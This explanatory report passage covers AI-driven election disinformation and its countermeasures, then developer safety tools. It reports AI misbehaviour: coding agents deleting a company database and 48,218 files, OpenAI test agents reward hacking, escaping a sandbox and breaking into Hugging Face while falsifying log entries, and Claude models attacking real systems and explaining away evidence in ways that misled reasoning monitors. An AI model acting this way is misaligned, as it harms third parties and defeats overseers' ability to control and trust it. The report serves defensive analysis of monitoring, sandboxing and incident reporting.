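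The average shift in opinion across an electorate is the share of people reached multiplied by the average shift among them. If a campaign drew 1 per cent of voters into conversations like those in the study, the shift across the electorate would be about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. Doubling the persuasive effect of each conversation would only double those figures, whereas reach can vary from a few hundred people to most of a country.

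Hundreds of millions of people already talk to popular chatbots every week, so a company that quietly slanted its chatbot's political answers might have more influence than any network of fake accounts. Outsiders would have to test the chatbot's answers to detect this, because searching for fake accounts would not reveal it.

### The elections of 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest trial so far of AI-made political content. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI. By the last weekend of the campaign, the count was close to 300. Spending on such advertisements had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

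One deepfake advertisement showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, in Michigan, laughing at cards that celebrated the 9/11 attacks. Both men won, and the Democrats' landslide matched many polls. These results are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because both men might have won by more without them. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that strategists in March thought such videos were effective. After the vote, researchers and strategists found that many of the videos had been too absurd to believe.

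Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another. Darren Linvill, who studies one such network at Clemson University, told the Associated Press in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) that it had "no chance" of swaying any real political conversation. He thought it was better at silencing people, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

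The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) attributes the apparently small effect of fakes to voters being quite discerning. The persuasion experiments suggest otherwise, and a better explanation is that the fakes reached few people. If so, the effect may not stay small, because an influencer or politician who shares a fake can give it the audience its makers lack.

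Romania's 2024 presidential election is the main reason for caution. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed, but it led to the annulment and a new election in May 2025.

### Signed records of origin

The main standard for provenance records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the whole file, and adds details such as the time and the device. It then signs this record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record and the check fails. Editing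 software can add its own signed entries, so the record can also show honest changes.

A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture is truthful, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. Signing can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. Records are also easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without one.

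### Watermarks

A *watermark* is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes across a picture that are too small for people to see but a detector can recognise.

SynthID watermarks text by influencing the model's choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to score the candidates, then favours those with high scores. The result reads normally but contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

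In a simplified version of a watermark, half of all tokens score high. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would then contain about 100 high-scoring tokens, while a watermarked one might contain 140. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach 140 by chance. In a post of 20 tokens, the same watermark would produce 14 high-scoring tokens instead of 10, and about 6 per cent of ordinary posts would have at least 14. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on short posts. They are also weak where the wording is nearly fixed, as in a list of dates, and rewriting the text can remove them.

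Dathathri and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Google's Gemini and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that experts reject some users' complaint that watermarks make writing worse. Uuk also reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

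### Why detectors mislead at scale

Detectors look for AI-made content that carries no identifying mark. Developers train a classifier on human-made and AI-made examples, and it learns features that distinguish the two, such as unusually predictable wording. New models write differently, so detectors go out of date. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023. In testing, it had caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing.

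Even a much better detector would flag mostly the wrong posts if machine-made disinformation were rare. Suppose 1 per cent of posts are machine-made disinformation, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. Out of 100,000 posts, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 it should and wrongly flag 4,950 of the other 99,000. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be machine-made disinformation, so a platform that deleted every flagged post would wrongly remove about five posts for each one it was right to remove.

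Cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 91 per cent. Using the original detector only on posts that are already suspect would help more. If half the posts from a group of accounts were disinformation, 95 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct.

The example also assumes, too generously, that the detector recognises disinformation. Real detectors mostly estimate whether a machine produced the text, and many honest people use AI to improve their writing. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

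### Finding fake accounts

Platforms can learn more from how accounts behave than from any single post. Accounts created in the same week, posting at the same moment and repeating the same points probably have one operator. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, used hundreds of such signals to examine 274,000 posts about six midterm contests. Cyabra classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated and considered one post in nine suspect, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Cyabra has an interest in finding fakes, but it also reported that real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X.

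AI could make these networks harder to spot. *The LLM arms race* (Kim, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that hold individual conversations and adapt their messages to what people say. Accounts run by these agents would not need to repeat one another's wording, though somebody would still have to create them and give them a common purpose.

Developers of closed models can also investigate disinformation campaigns, because the operators need accounts to use the models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. But an operator may use several models for different parts of its work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so a ban by one developer may only make it switch to another's model.

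It is hard to judge how well any of this worked in November. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA it was too early to say, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for the data. Some of those companies have cut the teams that look for disinformation campaigns. Governments could require the companies to give independent researchers access to their data, which would cost little and help improve the other defences.

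### One account per person

*Proof-of-personhood* schemes are meant to limit how many accounts one person can open. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for example by using an identity document or an eye scan, and gives them a digital credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains how the credential can work without revealing a name. The holder's device proves to a website that it has a valid credential and produces a code that stays the same for that website but differs for every other. The website can therefore refuse a second account, but cannot use the code to track the person across other sites.

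This would make a large network more expensive but not impossible. At a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per rented credential, 19,300 accounts would cost 193,000 dollars. A government could easily pay that, but a lone troublemaker probably could not. The credential also shows only that a person is behind the account, and that person can still let an AI model write every post.

### What open models leave unmarked

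Marking content works only if its makers cooperate or use a service that marks it for them. Anyone can run an open-weight model with software that adds no watermark, just as they can remove its other safeguards. Marks can therefore help people verify honest content, but a missing mark proves very little.

Labels may even mislead people about unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning. If most harmless AI pictures carried a label, an unlabelled fake from an open model might look more genuine.

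Provenance is most useful when a source signs everything it publishes. If an election office signed every notice about polling places, a journalist could treat an unsigned one as suspect. This would cover less than labelling everything online, but it would still work when fake notices came from open models.

### Labelling laws

The EU has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December to mark their output, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Companies that provide AI generators of text, pictures, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they have done so. The legal definition of a deepfake, quoted in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), covers depictions of places and events as well as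 people, provided they would falsely appear authentic.

AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Minor edits such as cropping do not require marking. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also applies from 2 August 2026. Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting it. The Act does not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find, and websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer generators that do not mark their output. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer signed records.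 The rule for hosting websites covers open models directly, but it cannot affect copies that people already have.

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 69 per cent of the advertisements it had identified by September carried no AI disclaimer. Even when disclaimers appear, they may not achieve much. The Straits Times described one in small, easily missed type, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels are still useful to investigators and journalists because they show how something was made.

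### Free speech and privacy

The Cato Institute objects to making the government an arbiter of truth, and prefers notes written by users and labels they can switch on. Its objection is strong against bans on false content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the constitutional protection of free speech. The objection is weaker against hidden marks, because recording that a machine made a picture doesn't require anyone to decide whether the picture is true. Compulsory visible labels are an intermediate case, because they can spoil a joke. The EU's rules allow a less intrusive disclosure for satirical and artistic works.

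Provenance records could also expose a photographer who documents police violence. The C2PA standard allows people to leave out their names, but a poorly chosen default setting could still reveal where and when they took a picture. Editors can reduce the danger by checking the original record and publishing only a copy signed by the newspaper.

Proof of personhood raises harder questions, because somebody has to check that each person is real. In 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, which scans irises to verify people, to stop collecting data in Spain. People without documents could also lose access to public debate, and a government that issued the only credential could refuse it to its critics. Having several independent issuers would help. Platforms could ask for a credential only from accounts that post hundreds of times a day, so that dissidents could still open ordinary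 accounts anonymously.

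## What safety tools for developers can prevent

Most people who build AI products would cause harm only by accident, unlike the people behind a network of fake accounts, who intend to deceive. In a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies said they plan to use more open-weight models over the next year. A company that replaces a closed model with a downloaded one takes over safety work that the closed model's developer used to do.

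Safety tools for developers exist, and many are free. How much they help depends on which accidents they prevent and whether careless developers use them.

### Two kinds of accident

Developers who train or adapt a model can accidentally weaken its safeguards. They can also unintentionally teach it *reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

Even a rich company struggles to keep faulty tasks out of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. During a month-long freeze, they flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. To test the effects of such faults, researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to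 break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. A start-up that adapts a model has far fewer people to look for these faults.

Developers who build agents on somebody else's model more often give the agent too much power. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a coding agent had destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a start-up. According to Smith, the agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine job when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted the data and the backups. Smith's account is a blog post written half a year later, so these details are less certain than the deletion itself. If they are right, a key that could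 delete everything was enough for PocketOS to lose its data, without an attacker or a faulty model.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The worst accident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, one of the best-equipped developers. In July the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got around the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

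*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The three had only six days at OpenAI and did not examine its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

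The sandbox failed, although OpenAI had checked it beforehand. OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections it gives customers, and it had not switched on the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When it later added the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for.

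People failed too. One team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company finally noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

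OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible. It paused some training to make these changes, at what it calls significant cost.

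### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The testing company Irregular had built the test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

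One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third stopped when it worked out that its target was real. None needed advanced techniques. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

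Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had given no reason to think its own systems would ever have found it. The complaint is fair, and the January incident, which Anthropic found in August, went undetected for much longer.

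Anthropic now runs hacking tests without internet access by default, checks the sandbox before each test and confirms that the task can be solved. It tells models what they may not do rather than what is supposedly impossible. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same.

### Shared tests

Developers can start with tests written by other people. Inspect, free software that AISI published in 2024, gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools if a task requires them, and scores the results. A small company can therefore use Inspect to run hacking or biology tests that specialists designed.

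Petri, which Anthropic published in 2025, tests for bad behaviour rather than dangerous abilities. The developer describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an agent finding evidence of fraud in a company's files. One model then plays the user and simulates the tools, while another scores the conversation. The main costs of both programs are tokens and the time of someone who can interpret the results.

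Tests like these can reveal large differences between models. When Anthropic recreated one of its accidents as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But Anthropic's checks before the accident had given no warning, because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real.

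Anthropic describes tests like Petri's as only proxies for real misbehaviour. A model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research that measures how easily Petri's conversations can be told apart from real use and whether giving the tester real deployment resources makes them more convincing.

Tests can also miss rare accidents. The six runs that Anthropic first found were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. If a failure occurred at random at that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing none. A clean result would be weak evidence that the product was safe, but the developer might still give the agent more power because of it.

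### Screening requests and answers

The filters that block dangerous requests can also catch private data in an answer, or instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email for an agent to read. Developers who use open models have to add filters themselves, but they can download screening models such as Meta's Llama Guard for free.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides the best-known measurements. In a test with 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, screening cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It increased the computing needed by about 24 per cent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. These are good results for a modest amount of extra computing, though a company that handles a million ordinary requests a day would wrongly refuse about 3,800 more of them.

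The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that people may get past such filters by dividing a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and that filters can delay answers and block legitimate scientific questions. The Forum is concerned with deliberate misuse in biology, but filters can also stop some accidents. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers it uses for Fable 5 would have blocked the three accidents it first reported. The classifiers were not running because the company wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

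### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox limits the damage even when tests and filters miss a mistake. An agent that edits a website needs a copy of the website's files, but not the customer database or an open connection to the internet. If it needs to look something up in the database, the developer can give it a key that only allows reading, not deleting. According to Smith's account, PocketOS could have kept its database if the key in its code had been limited in this way.

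Setting up permissions takes time, and an agent with fewer permissions is less useful. But a sandbox can save work, because people no longer have to approve every harmless action. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84 per cent when its staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. That figure does not show how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

Working on copies protects the originals only if the two are fully separate. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well, but in the last, the test area contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes. This is weak evidence because the story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the mistake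 is easy to make.

Some tasks require an agent to use the internet. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. A developer can restrict an agent to named websites, but still needs to monitor what it does on them.

### Undoing mistakes and asking first

Backups are the cheapest protection against a destructive agent, if the agent cannot reach them. The developer in TechRadar's story had no copy on another machine, which other programmers considered a basic mistake. A company can also set its database to keep deleted records for a week before removing them permanently. This uses some storage and may conflict with a duty to erase personal data quickly. It would not help if the agent had already sent a message or leaked a secret.

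Developers can have an agent ask a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone before it acts, because nobody can stop a nine-second deletion once it has begun. Confirmation works less well if the agent asks constantly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people who approve almost everything may stop reading. Developers should therefore reserve confirmation for actions such as payments, publication and permanent deletion. The approval rate does not show how often people caught a dangerous request, so the number of accidents this would prevent is uncertain.

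### Logs and monitors

A log records what an agent did, and a monitor checks it for problems. Monitors can catch misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, if someone runs them while the agent is working. The company has to pay for computing, storage and staff to respond to alarms, and it has to protect any private customer data in the logs.

Anthropic tested several monitors on its own accidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the ones built into Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three accidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 accident, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated and this misled the monitor too. A monitor that also checks network traffic would be harder to mislead this way.

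Agents can also tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts checked, though always on a small scale. Developers should keep logs where the agent cannot change them.

Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, and Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. A small company without staff on duty at night would do better with a monitor that stops the agent automatically, even if it occasionally interrupts legitimate work.

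### Reporting accidents

The last tool, reporting, helps other developers avoid the same accident. Anthropic would probably have taken longer to find its own accidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the one involving Hugging Face. This is the best evidence so far that reporting works, though it is a single case.

As with cyberattacks, fear of legal consequences can keep companies quiet about accidents. Aviation offers a way around this. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots and controllers report mistakes, in most cases with some protection from punishment. No comparable system is widely used for AI. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is an AI-written summary of press coverage, and an accident at a small company may never reach the press.

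Serious accidents also need outside investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish which safeguards were running, whether training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's repairs would fix the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff and let them publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This is clearly better than the six days METR had at OpenAI, but no outside body could investigate thousands of start-ups so thoroughly.

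### What happens when only some developers use a tool

Suppose that 10,000 developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Together they would cause ten accidents a year on average. If 60 per cent of them adopt a tool that halves the risk, the adopters would cause three accidents instead of six. The others would still cause four, so the total would fall from ten to seven.

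| Assumptions | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the tool | 10 |
| 60% use it, and all developers are equally careless | 7 |
| 60% use it, but the other 40% would cause eight of the ten accidents | 9 |
| 60% use it, all are equally careless, and there are 50% more developers | 10.5 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a developer who installs a sandbox is likely to have backups already, while someone in a hurry may have neither. If careful developers adopt the tool first, it prevents one accident a year instead of three.

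The last row shows how a tool can lower the risk per developer without reducing the total number of accidents. If safety tools make agents reliable enough for more companies to use, the number of agents may grow faster than the risk from each one falls. This is no reason to withhold the tools, because more people would also benefit from the agents.

Safety tools for developers don't stop people who intend harm, because they can switch the tools off. They could even use a shared test of dangerous abilities to choose the best model for their purpose. Only defences outside the developer's control, such as DNA screening and software updates, can help against them.

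### Reaching the careless

Safe defaults are the best way to reach careless developers, because they work without anyone learning about them. The few companies that make popular coding agents could ship them with the sandbox on, network access off and permanent deletion blocked. Database companies could keep deleted data for a week unless a customer chose otherwise. In the table's third row, if defaults reached seven-eighths of the careless developers, accidents would fall from 9 to 5.5. Some developers would switch off protections that slowed them down, so these companies have to keep false alarms rare.

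Large customers can demand the same protections. A hospital could refuse to buy an agent unless the seller showed that it had narrow permissions, separate backups and a log. Similarly, in 2014 Britain began to require its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic computer security, for some government contracts. According to the British government, organisations with the certificate make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so the certificate probably accounts for only part of the difference. Purchasing rules also don't affect developers who sell nothing, and suppliers can fill in the required forms without changing anything.

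Insurers could charge less to companies that use the tools, but they need records of past accidents to set a fair price, and few exist. Better accident reporting would also help here by providing those records. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A company that knows it is uninsured has more reason to be careful, but a start-up with little money may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

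Existing AI laws concentrate on the largest developers. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but only if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This excludes almost everyone who adapts a model or builds an agent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues, writing in 2025, note that it encourages developers of open models to document them and explain the risks to the companies that build on them, which would help a careful start-up. But at that time, some large developers still had no detailed safety framework, and outsiders could not check whether the others followed theirs. Licences are also weak safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

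Liability law reaches smaller companies. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will treat software as a product, so people harmed by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves some software uncovered. When an agent deletes a customer's records, courts will still have to decide whether the fault lies with the company that gave it access, the agent's maker or the model's developer. Holding the agent's maker partly responsible if it shipped the product with basic protections switched off would give makers a strong reason to choose safe defaults for all users.
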